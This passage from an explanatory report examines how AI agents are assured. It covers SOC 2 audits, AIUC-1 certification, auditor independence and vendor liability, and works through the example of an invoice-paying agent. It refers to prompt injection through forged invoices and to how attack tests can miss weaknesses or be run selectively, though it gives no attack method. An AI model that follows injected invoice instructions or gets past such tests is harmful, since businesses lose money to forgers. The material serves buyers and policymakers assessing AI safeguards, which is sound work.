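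US accounting firms also normally undergo peer review every three years, in which another firm examines a selection of their work. Pawlicki says that most companies hire credible accountants and most reports are sound. The AICPA has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Delve allegations don't contradict the claim, because they concern one tool provider and a handful of audit firms.

Still, if Deepdelver's account is correct, these protections failed to expose the problem. A reviewer who opens one SOC 2 file may find it complete and well written, and can't see that hundreds of other clients have the same one. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that a single file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. When deadlines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers should compare several files,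 often about five, from different partners at the firm. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the examinations probably didn't meet professional standards.

This is a sensible response to copied reports, although the consequences can be mild. A firm that does badly may have to revise its quality procedures or have an outsider review its finished work. It faces serious penalties only if someone reports it to a state licensing board.

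Buyers can use some of these protections themselves. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) cites an AICPA database that lists a firm's peer review status and latest review date. The wholesaler's bookkeeper could look up the accountant there in a few minutes, then check with the state board that the license is valid. ComplianceHub.Wiki advises buyers to be suspicious of a vendor that got SOC 2, the security standard ISO 27001 and compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, in a single package for under $15,000 in under 60 days. A genuine Type II report with a six-month test period can't be ready in 60 days.

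The bookkeeper should also ask for the full report rather than a badge and read four parts of it:

- The description, to see whether it mentions the invoice agent at all or only the vendor's older products
- The dates, because a nine-month test period leaves three months of the year unexamined
- The exceptions, with the vendor's explanation of each
- The list of controls left to the customer, which is in effect a list of jobs for the wholesaler

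A few exceptions shouldn't put the wholesaler off. A company of five people will occasionally forget to remove a login on time, and an accountant who looked carefully would probably notice. A report that lists two small lapses and when the vendor corrected them is some evidence that the accountant did the work.

### The AICPA's proposed changes

In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft revision of the Trust Services Criteria that would address AI directly. The draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data), training data handling, disclosure of AI-generated output, and the risks of automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The public can comment until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to examinations that start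 on or after 31 December 2027. Companies may adopt it earlier, but many buyers won't see a report based on it before 2028.

Prompt manipulation and model monitoring are two of the invoice agent's main weaknesses, so the draft would fill a real gap. But a point of focus is weaker than a criterion. It is something a company and its accountant should consider when they decide whether the controls meet a criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the AICPA's existing guide, a company's controls don't have to address every point of focus. If that stays the same, the vendor could receive a clean report without testing its agent against a forged invoice. The wholesaler could at least ask which of the vendor's controls deals with prompt manipulation, and be wary if none does.

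*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is asking for comments on a second draft, from November 2026, with new criteria for what companies must include in the system description. The description determines how much a reader can learn about an agent. A vendor that calls its product "a cloud-based payment platform" may not mention that a rented AI model chooses the payments. A useful description would name the model and its version, list the tools it can use, and state who can change the prompts and which payments need a person's approval.

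The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are developing a separate assurance offering for AI systems and agents. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the offering should launch fully in early 2027.

A vendor doesn't have to wait for any of this, because it already chooses its own controls. The invoice vendor could promise customers that every new version will pass a test with 300 forged invoices before release, and that it will keep the results of every run. If it released 12 versions during the audit period, the accountant could check that each one was tested, that the vendor applied its pass mark, and that the computer's own logs show no runs missing from the record. This would make it much harder to run the test ten times and publish only the best result. The accountant still wouldn't judge whether the forged invoices were difficult enough to fool the agent, which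 takes someone who knows how to attack agents.

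## Certification of agents and the independence of auditors

A SOC 2 examination doesn't require anyone to attack the agent. Certification, in which a third party decides that a product or organization meets a published standard, can add this test if the standard requires it. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires such attacks. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a startup that also sells insurance for agents. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million and that its founders included an early Anthropic employee and the former chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

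### How a vendor gets certified

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial regulators), describes how certification work is divided. Outside auditors assess the vendor's controls, while AIUC tests the agent and decides whether to issue the certificate. The invoice vendor would go through six steps.

1. Scoping. The vendor settles which agent to certify. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest.
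2. Preparation. AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and help the vendor fix what is missing.
3. Testing. AIUC attacks the agent, for example with prompt injection, and checks whether it invents facts or misuses its tools.
4. Audit. An accredited firm checks the vendor's controls. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review the code, configuration and logs of the working product.
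5. Decision. AIUC reviews the results and issues a certificate that lasts 12 months.
6. Retests. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the auditor reviews the controls again after a year.

Schellman says most organizations need four to eight weeks to get the certificate. They receive a badge and an audit report with test results, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

The July 2026 release of the standard has 51 requirements in six areas.

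| Area | Requirements | An example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | One customer's invoices must not reach another customer |
| Security | 10 | Outsiders try prompt injection at least every quarter |
| Safety | 12 | The vendor lists the agent's main risks, and outsiders test for them |
| Reliability | 4 | The agent uses only approved tools, within set limits |
| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves changes to the model or prompts |
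| Society | 2 | The vendor guards against use of the agent for cyber attacks or weapons |

The number of requirements in an area is a poor guide to its importance. Accountability has the most requirements, many of them about documents and procedures. But the safety of the wholesaler's money depends mainly on two of the four reliability requirements, which restrict how the agent uses tools and require outsiders to test those restrictions every quarter.

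Some safeguards that a buyer might take for granted are optional. In an early 2026 listing on Amazon's AWS marketplace, a consultant counted 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones. The optional ones include human approval for sensitive actions and a way for users to pause or stop the agent. The standard also calls for transaction caps but doesn't specify how high they may be. An invoice agent could therefore hold the certificate even if nobody approved its payments.

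One requirement even works against openness, because it obliges vendors to control the release of technical details that could help an attacker, such as system configurations and performance metrics. The invoice vendor might cite it as a reason not to publish a detailed test report. The vendor could still show the report to customers in private, which would satisfy the wholesaler, but outsiders would be unable to compare vendors.

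### What the tests can miss

KPMG (2026) says its aIQ Capture platform went through more than 900 technical tests before it received the certificate. Those tests covered several kinds of failure, so fewer tests covered each kind. Suppose 150 of 900 tests used forged invoices and the agent resisted them all. The 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate of such attacks would be 2%, and at that rate a forger who sent 50 invoices would have a 64% chance of getting at least one paid.

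None of the 51 requirements sets a pass mark. The wholesaler would have to check the audit report for how many attacks succeeded and what the vendor did about them.

A test could also miss the most important attack. Two of the requirements call for testing whether the agent takes unauthorized actions and whether it resists the high-risk outcomes on the vendor's own list. If the agent pays $400 to a forger, it has used an approved tool within its limit, so the first test might not count this as a failure. The second test would cover it only if the vendor listed paying forged invoices as a risk. A vendor that knows its agent often pays them has a reason to leave that risk off the list, although AIUC could insist on including it.

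Quarterly retests leave gaps too. If the model developer updates the rented model at a random point in the quarter, customers will use the changed agent for six or seven weeks on average before AIUC next tests it. The standard requires the vendor to decide which changes need approval, and gives the example of a change that moves test performance by 10% or more. Under that threshold, a fall from 99% to 90% of invoices handled correctly wouldn't need approval, although the wholesaler's monthly errors would rise from 20 to 200. The vendor's own daily tests would reveal such a fall much sooner than the quarterly retests.

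### Which agent holds the certificate

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in his independent review, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to certify. The vendor also has discretion over which tools, data and uses the audit covers. For instance, the invoice vendor might sell a second agent that only answers suppliers' questions. It could certify that one and put the badge on its home page, where the wholesaler would assume it covered payments.

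Fieldguide, which holds the certificate and sells AI software to auditors, warns that a vendor can certify a general-purpose chatbot and leave the agent that does the customer's work untested. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular customer's installation is set up properly.

AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani was less careful when Fieldguide announced its own certificate. He said that "auditors can now confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy", as quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Two months later AIUC told the regulators that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and the wholesaler should rely on that later statement.

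Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also recommends looking more closely at the safety and society areas, where a vendor can satisfy some requirements with documents alone. The wholesaler's bookkeeper could ask the vendor to mark the passages in the report that name the payment agent and its bank connection. If the vendor can't find any, the certificate doesn't cover them.

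The certificate is also still mainly for larger companies. KPMG, which holds one, names Fin (Intercom's customer-service agent), Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders, and UiPath, ElevenLabs, BlackLine and Fieldguide also have one. None of these nine companies is nearly as small as the invoice vendor. There may be smaller holders that are harder to find because their certificates would get less publicity. But a five-person company has to meet the same mandatory requirements as a large company with the same kind of agent. If it spent four hours documenting each of the 51, that would take 204 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time, before it paid any fees.

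### Certificates for management systems

A larger vendor may also hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organization manages its use or development of AI. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* explains that the organization itself defines the system when it sets the scope of the audit. An auditor then checks the documents and visits or interviews the company to see whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditor returns every year.

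Tamura writes in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* that the certificate can signal that an organization gives priority to ethical and accountable AI governance. Even if it does, it doesn't show how the organization's agents behave. If the invoice vendor found that forged invoices fooled its agent in 5% of tests, it might record the risk, assign someone to it, accept it until the next release and still meet the standard. The wholesaler would know from the certificate that the vendor had an orderly way of dealing with such risks, but might not learn about the failed tests.

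ISO/IEC 42001, however, has a stronger system for overseeing certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including what their auditors must know about AI. National accreditation bodies assess whether each certifier follows these rules. BSI, the British standards organization, has accreditation from British, American and Dutch bodies. It also audits controls for AIUC-1, but AIUC accredits it for that work.

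The difference matters because of the second step in AIUC's process. Under the international rules, a certifier can't advise a client on how to meet a standard and then certify the result, since it would be judging its own advice. AIUC-1 has a similar rule for auditors, who can't also provide preparatory services, according to the AWS listing. But AIUC's own staff help vendors close the gaps, and AIUC later decides whether those vendors pass.

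| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The AICPA | International standards committees | AIUC, with a consortium of advisers |
| Who vets the auditors | State licensing boards and peer reviewers | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Who chooses the auditor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| Who attacks the agent | Nobody, unless the vendor's controls include it | Nobody, unless the vendor's procedures include it | AIUC |
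| Who issues the result | The accountant | The certifier | AIUC |
| Does the issuer sell insurance on the product? | No | No | Yes |

### The joint offering with the AICPA

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would combine their work. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the offering as joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

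Combining SOC 2 with AIUC's tests makes sense because SOC 2 covers how the vendor handles customers' data, while AIUC's tests cover how the agent behaves. Some evidence, such as records of who approved each change, could serve for both, which might save a small vendor time. Accountants who take part would still risk their licenses.

The offering does less for independence, because a second standard doesn't stop a vendor from choosing a lenient accountant. It could also make AIUC's tests more influential. If thousands of accounting firms rely on one startup's attack methods, any kind of attack those methods omit will go untested across the whole market. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few testers or methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

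### AIUC's conflicting roles

Zeltser considers AIUC's business model a bigger concern than the choice of scope or auditor. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser credits Zack Korman, another critic of the scheme, with arguing that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. A demanding standard would put off potential customers, and each failed test would cost AIUC a certificate fee and possibly an insurance sale. Nobody outside the company is responsible for checking whether AIUC has become too lenient.

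One advantage of this arrangement over SOC 2 is that a vendor can't avoid a hard attack test by choosing a more lenient tester, because AIUC runs all the tests. AIUC would lose the client only if the vendor gave up on the certificate. The advantage would shrink if competing certificates appeared and buyers treated them as equivalent.

AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. The argument is good in principle, like Grossman's case for warranties, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear.

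AIUC probably doesn't bear most of the risk on its insurance policies. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, says traditional insurers back the policy. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* (whyyoushouldjoin) describes policies with limits of up to $50 million and also says insurance carriers back them. Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026) says AIUC has raised $40 million, which is less than a single claim for the full $50 million. Unless other companies can pay such a claim, the policy would be worth little.

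Suppose, using invented figures, that certifying and insuring a weak agent would earn AIUC $40,000 a year and carry a 10% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If AIUC paid the whole claim, it would lose $60,000 a year on average and should refuse. If it paid only a tenth, it would make $30,000 a year on average and might accept. The insurers behind the policy would still lose money, so they have a reason to check AIUC's work. AIUC would suffer if they stopped backing it, which restrains it, but more slowly than a direct loss would.

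The argument also applies only to certified agents whose vendors buy the insurance, and only to losses the policy covers. If a vendor takes the certificate alone and its agent fails, AIUC loses only some reputation. The wholesaler could ask the vendor whether it has also bought the insurance, and what share of a claim AIUC would pay itself.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Critics of these arrangements assume that auditors go easy on the companies that choose and pay them. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this directly. Many factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year trial with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, four things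 changed:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

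These figures show how little a buyer can learn from an auditor in that position. If 59 of 100 factories break the limit and auditors report only seven, 93 factories get a clean report. At most 41 of those 93, or 44%, are within the limit. Without a report, an observer would have put the chance that a factory was within the limit at 41%, so a clean report raised it by only about three percentage points, roughly as much as the security badge in the earlier example.

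Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. If that reduction applied to the 52 false reports in this example, about ten would remain, and a clean report would raise the chance that a factory was clean from 41% to about 80%. Factories also cut their emissions once they faced honest auditors, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

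Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so they evidently knew how to take a correct reading. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the problem, and that replacing bad auditors with better-trained ones wouldn't have solved it.

The experiment's findings don't apply perfectly to AI agents. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The factories also faced a regulator that could punish them, whereas a wholesaler can only refuse to buy. And an agent test leaves more room for judgment than a pollution reading, because a lenient tester can choose easy attacks and still report the results accurately.

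### Credit ratings

AIUC's chief executive names Moody's, the credit rating agency, as one of the models for AIUC-1, according to TBPN Digest. Zeltser makes the same comparison as a warning. Bond issuers pay agencies such as Moody's to rate their bonds, and many people blame this arrangement for inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The US commission that investigated the crisis reported that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

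The downgrades alone don't prove that fees were to blame. House prices fell across the country, and the agencies had assumed in their models that this was very unlikely. An honest agency with the same models would also have made large mistakes.

Better evidence comes from the early 1970s, when the rating agencies began charging bond issuers instead of investors. Moody's switched in 1970, but S&P still charged investors for most of its corporate ratings until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. S&P's ratings rose once it began charging issuers too, and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds with the greatest conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

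Because both agencies rated the same bonds, differences in bond quality can't explain the gap. Issuers that paid might have shared more good news with the agency, but this doesn't easily explain why ratings rose most where fees were largest. Both agencies also had valuable reputations, but their ratings still rose. AIUC's reputation is much newer, so concern for it is unlikely to be a sufficient safeguard by itself.

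### Ways to make certifiers more independent

The Gujarat reforms could carry over to agent certification, though some would be easier to adopt than others.

Random assignment requires several auditors. In February 2026, AIUC-1 had only one accredited audit firm, Schellman, but BSI and Sensiba have since joined it. AIUC could assign one of the three by lot, which would also break the kind of referral ties that critics saw in the Delve case. A vendor could no longer pick an auditor that understands its business, and the audit might take longer. Random assignment wouldn't affect the attack tests, because AIUC runs them all. For those, the scheme would need at least one other qualified laboratory.

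Under central payment, the vendor pays a fund and the fund pays the auditor. This helps only if whoever runs the fund doesn't gain when an agent passes. AIUC would be a poor choice because it profits from certificates. A nonprofit could run the fund more credibly. The Cloud Security Alliance, for example, already lets companies show their AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of cloud and AI providers (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), although it also helped develop the standard. A simpler improvement would be for the vendor to pay the full fee before the tests begin, whatever the result. The auditor would then lose no immediate income by failing the agent, though it would still want the vendor to come back the next year.

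Repeat checks are probably the most practical of these reforms. Suppose a second laboratory repeats a random fifth of the tests. A tester that falsified one result would have a 20% chance of being caught. With five false results the chance would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and with ten it would be 89%. If the original tests cost $10,000 (an invented figure), repeating a fifth of them would add about $2,000, or $40 for each of the invoice vendor's 50 customers.

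Agents are also easier to recheck than factories. A chimney's emissions differ from day to day, but a second laboratory can run the same version of an agent on the same forged invoice a week after the first. The second laboratory should also add some attacks of its own, because the first laboratory's may have been too easy. If it tried 60 new attacks on an agent that falls for 5% of them, it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one succeed.

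AIUC could improve its credibility at almost no cost by publishing how many vendors applied, how many failed or gave up, and how many lost their certificates after a retest. Buyers can learn much more from a scheme that rejects one applicant in four than from one that rejects nobody. The number of failures can still mislead, because AIUC helps applicants fix problems before the final decision. It should also report how agents did on their first attempt.

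A more ambitious proposal is to stop those who sell audits from writing the standards. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue for separate boards to oversee how AI auditing develops. They think that simply creating more audit standards can do harm, because inconsistent ones multiply and people ignore them. The invoice vendor already faces this problem on a small scale. SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 all cover who approves changes to its product, so it may have to document the same answer three times. A board could reduce the duplication and would have no reason to favor an easy test. However, it would need funding and might struggle to keep up with attacks that change every few months, whereas AIUC revises its standard every quarter.

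### Insurers as assessors

Another possibility is to have whoever pays for the losses do the assessment. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), argues for doing this with the largest AI developers. It responds to proposals under which governments would set safety goals and license private organizations to certify that developers meet them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organizations. Connecticut has already passed a law for a pilot program with up to five of them.

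Supporters of these proposals expect private verifiers to understand the technology better than a government agency would, and they expect competition to keep the verifiers' standards up to date. LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, so competition could just as easily reward the most lenient. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer also wants to win the developer's business, but it loses its own money on claims if it underestimates the danger. This gives it a reason to be accurate that a verifier on a fixed fee doesn't have.

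The Gujarat experiment offers some support for this reasoning, since auditors there did better under a system that included pay for accuracy. But an insurer's reward for accuracy comes much later. A bad agent might run for two years before a large claim, and by then the insurer may have sold hundreds of similar policies. An insurer also cares only about losses that someone notices, can prove and can claim under the policy, so it loses nothing if the invoice agent leaks the wholesaler's price list and nobody finds out.

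The main difficulty for a small vendor is the cost of the assessment. An insurer that collects a $5,000 annual premium can't spend $40,000 testing the agent. It will probably send a questionnaire or ask for a certificate, and then the assessment again comes from a company that the vendor pays. LawAI's proposal suits a large developer much better, because its premiums could pay for a team of specialists.

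*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes that governments license independent verifiers whose assessments insurers can use to set prices. For small vendors, several insurers could share the cost of one laboratory and choose the tests themselves. If 200 vendors each paid a $5,000 annual premium and the insurers set aside a tenth of it, the laboratory would have $100,000 a year. At $10,000 per test, that would pay for full attack tests of agents from ten vendors, or one in twenty. The insurers could pick those ten at random and without warning, which would give every vendor some reason to keep its agent safe between certificates.

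## What liability law and contracts add

A vendor that must pay for the harm its agent causes has a reason to prevent that harm, even if nobody audits it. Agreeing to pay can also signal that the agent is safe, because the agreement usually costs more for a vendor with an unsafe agent. How much this helps the wholesaler depends on what the contract and the law require the vendor to pay, and on whether the vendor has the money.

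### What vendors promise

Suppose the invoice agent pays $40,000 to a forger and the wholesaler can't get it back. The wholesaler still owes the real supplier, so it turns to its contract with the vendor.

| Term | What it does | What the wholesaler might get |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The vendor promises a fact about the product, such as that it works as its documentation describes | Damages up to the cap, if the documentation rules out such a payment |
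| Indemnity | The vendor pays if an outsider makes certain claims against the customer, such as copyright infringement | Usually nothing |
| Service credit | The vendor gives a discount if it misses a performance target, usually for uptime or response time | Nothing, because the agent was running |
| Liability cap | The contract limits the total the vendor can owe | At most $12,000, if the cap is one year's fees |

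Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that buy agents, describes almost the same case. If an agent wrongly authorizes a supplier payment, the vendor's disclaimers often protect the vendor from liability, even when the customer has set the agent up correctly. Vendors typically supply software "as is", without promising that it is accurate or fit for the job. Many contracts also exclude liability for indirect losses. A court would probably treat the $40,000 as a direct loss, but if the unpaid supplier stops deliveries, the wholesaler's lost profit might count as indirect.

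Warranties seem to be rarer for AI than for other software. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, showing that 17% of AI contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for online software. The article doesn't give the sample size, so the gap is only a rough guide.

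Caps on liability are nearly universal. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) draws on 16,140 signed agreements, including software contracts and confidentiality agreements. Of the software contracts, 99% set the cap as a multiple of the fees, and 96% set it equal to the fees. The companies that signed these contracts all used Common Paper's standard contracts, which may explain some of the uniformity.

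With a cap of one year's fees, the wholesaler would recover at most $12,000, or 30% of the $40,000 it lost. If hiring a lawyer cost $15,000, the claim wouldn't be worth pursuing. If the forger had emptied the $200,000 account, the wholesaler could recover at most 6% of its loss.

Some contracts make exceptions to the cap. Common Paper found that the share of contracts with some unlimited claims rose from 1.1% to 10.2% in a year. But these exceptions tend to cover extreme cases such as fraud, willful misconduct and gross negligence, and a loss caused by an agent accepting a convincing forgery may involve none of them. Some vendors have also added clauses that make the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI output.

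The invoice vendor can't pass much of a loss on to the model developer either. According to the trade publication Reworked, every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims warranties of accuracy, and they typically cap damages at 12 months' fees. At the hypothetical five cents per invoice, the vendor would pay $60,000 a year in model fees to serve 50 customers the size of the wholesaler. Under such a cap, it could recover at most that amount, even if a fault in the model had cost its customers millions.

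### Better terms as a signal

Buyers with more bargaining power are asking for more. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that sophisticated buyers want performance warranties and liability tied to results, and that vendors are resisting some of these terms. PYMNTS's *Contracting for Agentic AI Is Starting to Look Like Outsourcing* lists measures that such contracts could use, including the financial error rate and how often a person has to intervene. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) suggests that vendors sell a finished service instead of access to software. The invoice vendor would then be selling correctly paid invoices, which would make it harder to disclaim responsibility for wrong ones.

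A small vendor could make such a promise before a customer demands it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that companies whose agents make transactions might gain a competitive advantage by accepting some fiduciary duties, legal duties to put the customer's interests first. Fiduciary duties are broad, however, so a five-person company might prefer to promise something narrower that it can control.

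For example, the vendor could refund any payment that its agent sends to an account not on the supplier list, up to $40,000 per customer per year. Suppose each customer's yearly chance of a $40,000 loss is 0.1% with a sound vendor and 2% with an unsound one. Across 50 customers, refunds would cost the sound vendor an average of $2,000 a year and the unsound one $40,000. If each customer would pay $300 more a year for the promise, the vendor would take in an extra $15,000. The sound vendor would gain $13,000 a year and the unsound one would lose $25,000, so only the sound vendor should make the promise.

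This reasoning fails if the unsound vendor can't pay. Suppose it keeps only $20,000 in the company and again faces a 2% chance each year of a flaw, but this time the flaw would hit all its customers at once. Its expected loss is then only $400 a year (2% × $20,000), and the false promise earns it $14,600.

A promise to pay is therefore weak evidence until the wholesaler knows where the money would come from. The wholesaler could ask for the vendor's latest accounts, or for a deposit held by a third party. It could also pay the vendor at the end of each quarter, so that it can deduct up to $3,000 after a bad payment without suing anyone. The contract should include that right to deduct.

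### Vendors that cannot pay

Lawyers call a company judgment proof if it can't pay everything a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that such parties take too little care and are too willing to take up dangerous activities. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one, because they can't lose more than they have.

Suppose one flaw in the invoice agent would cost each of the 50 customers $40,000, or $2 million in all. A precaution that costs $10,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of that loss from 1.0% to 0.4%. This would reduce expected harm by $12,000 a year (0.6% × $2 million), so the precaution is worth buying. But a vendor with $400,000 in assets can pay no more than that, so the precaution would save it only $2,400 a year in expected payments (0.6% × $400,000). The vendor therefore has a financial reason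 to skip it.

| Vendor | The most it could have to pay | Expected saving from the precaution | Does it pay to buy the precaution for $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample assets, no cap | $2,000,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Ample assets, cap of one year's fees | $600,000 | $3,600 | No |
| $400,000 in assets, no cap | $400,000 | $2,400 | No |
| $400,000 in assets, cap of one year's fees | $400,000 | $2,400 | No |

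A fee cap can also lead a rich vendor to skip the precaution. For a vendor with $400,000, removing the cap changes nothing in this example, because 50 capped claims already total more than it has. Removing the cap matters more for isolated mistakes. If only the wholesaler loses $40,000, the vendor could pay it all, but the cap limits what it owes to $12,000.

If all 50 customers claimed at once, with no cap and no legal costs, each would get $8,000. If the wholesaler alone had negotiated an uncapped contract and everyone shared in proportion to their claims, it would get about $25,500 and the others about $7,600 each. Most of the wholesaler's gain would come from the other customers.

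The vendor could also lose its future profits, which gives it another reason to take care. If those were worth another $600,000, it would have $1 million at stake and the precaution would save it $6,000, still less than the $10,000 cost. The vendor would need about $1.67 million at stake ($10,000/0.006) to break even on the precaution. Some founders would buy it anyway out of conscience or professional pride, but the wholesaler can't see those motives in a contract.

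The same gap can lead a vendor to launch a feature it shouldn't. Suppose automatic refunds would bring in $5,000 a year in profit but add a 0.4% yearly chance of a $2 million loss. The expected harm is $8,000 a year, which is more than the profit. But the vendor's expected payment is only $1,600, so launching the feature still looks profitable.

Insurance could cover damages that a small developer can't pay, but Shavell found that companies with few assets have less reason to buy it, because part of the premium covers losses they would not have paid without insurance.

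### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a vendor pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful, though product liability law also requires that the product was defective. Under a negligence rule, the vendor pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Shavell showed that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes enough care avoids liability entirely, while under strict liability care only makes it less likely.

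In the $2 million example, suppose a court would count the $10,000 precaution as reasonable care. A vendor that buys it then eliminates its 1.0% yearly chance of having to pay, rather than reducing that chance by 0.6 percentage points. The minimum assets at which the precaution is worthwhile fall from $1.67 million to $1 million. The vendor with $400,000 would still skip it, since its expected saving would be only $4,000.

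Court errors can erase this advantage, however. Suppose customers can prove negligence against a careless vendor only 60% of the time, because they lack its logs, while a careful vendor wrongly loses 25% of its cases. The precaution then reduces the yearly chance of having to pay from 0.6% (60% × 1.0%) to 0.1% (25% × 0.4%). That is a smaller reduction than under strict liability, and a vendor would need $2 million in assets to find the precaution worthwhile. Records of tests and code changes therefore matter more under a negligence rule, because they help a court tell a careful vendor from a careless one.

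Economists also disagree about the theory. Shavell's model assumes that taking care requires effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that the result reverses when care costs money, with companies taking more care under strict liability. One reason is that a company facing bankruptcy would lose the money to its creditors anyway, so safety spending effectively costs it less. This effect is tiny in the invoice example, because the chance of bankruptcy from the flaw is at most 1% a year. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also consider victims who never sue, and find that either rule can work better, depending partly on how precautions work. The wholesaler would be such a victim if it never noticed a leak.

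Strict liability helps a small entrant because nobody has to argue about what reasonable care means for a new kind of product. But the entrant would have to pay even for attacks that no vendor knew how to stop. After buying the precaution, the vendor in the example would still cause $8,000 a year in expected harm, or $160 per customer. It could add that amount to its price, but it couldn't pay a $2 million claim.

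A law could require vendors to hold enough assets to pay for the harm their agents cause. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such requirements can make companies more careful but can also keep out those with few assets, even when their products are worth having. A $2 million minimum would exclude the five-person company no matter how safe its agent was.

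Strict liability can also make customers less careful. Victims in Shavell's 1986 model can't affect the risk, but the wholesaler can reduce it by keeping its supplier list current. A small vendor could reasonably compromise by accepting strict liability by contract for the few things its own code controls, such as payments to unlisted accounts, and being liable for everything else only if it was negligent. The wholesaler would then have to prove negligence only for the less predictable failures.

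### EU product liability

The European Union has extended strict liability for defective products to software. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that suppliers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It covers AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, according to the introduction to the adopted text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

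Several of its rules would be demanding for an agent vendor. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own software updates introduce. Its liability isn't reduced when an attacker exploits a weakness that made the product defective, so it couldn't reduce its liability for a prompt injection by blaming the attacker. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but that defense is unlikely to succeed for prompt injection, which is well known. The manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

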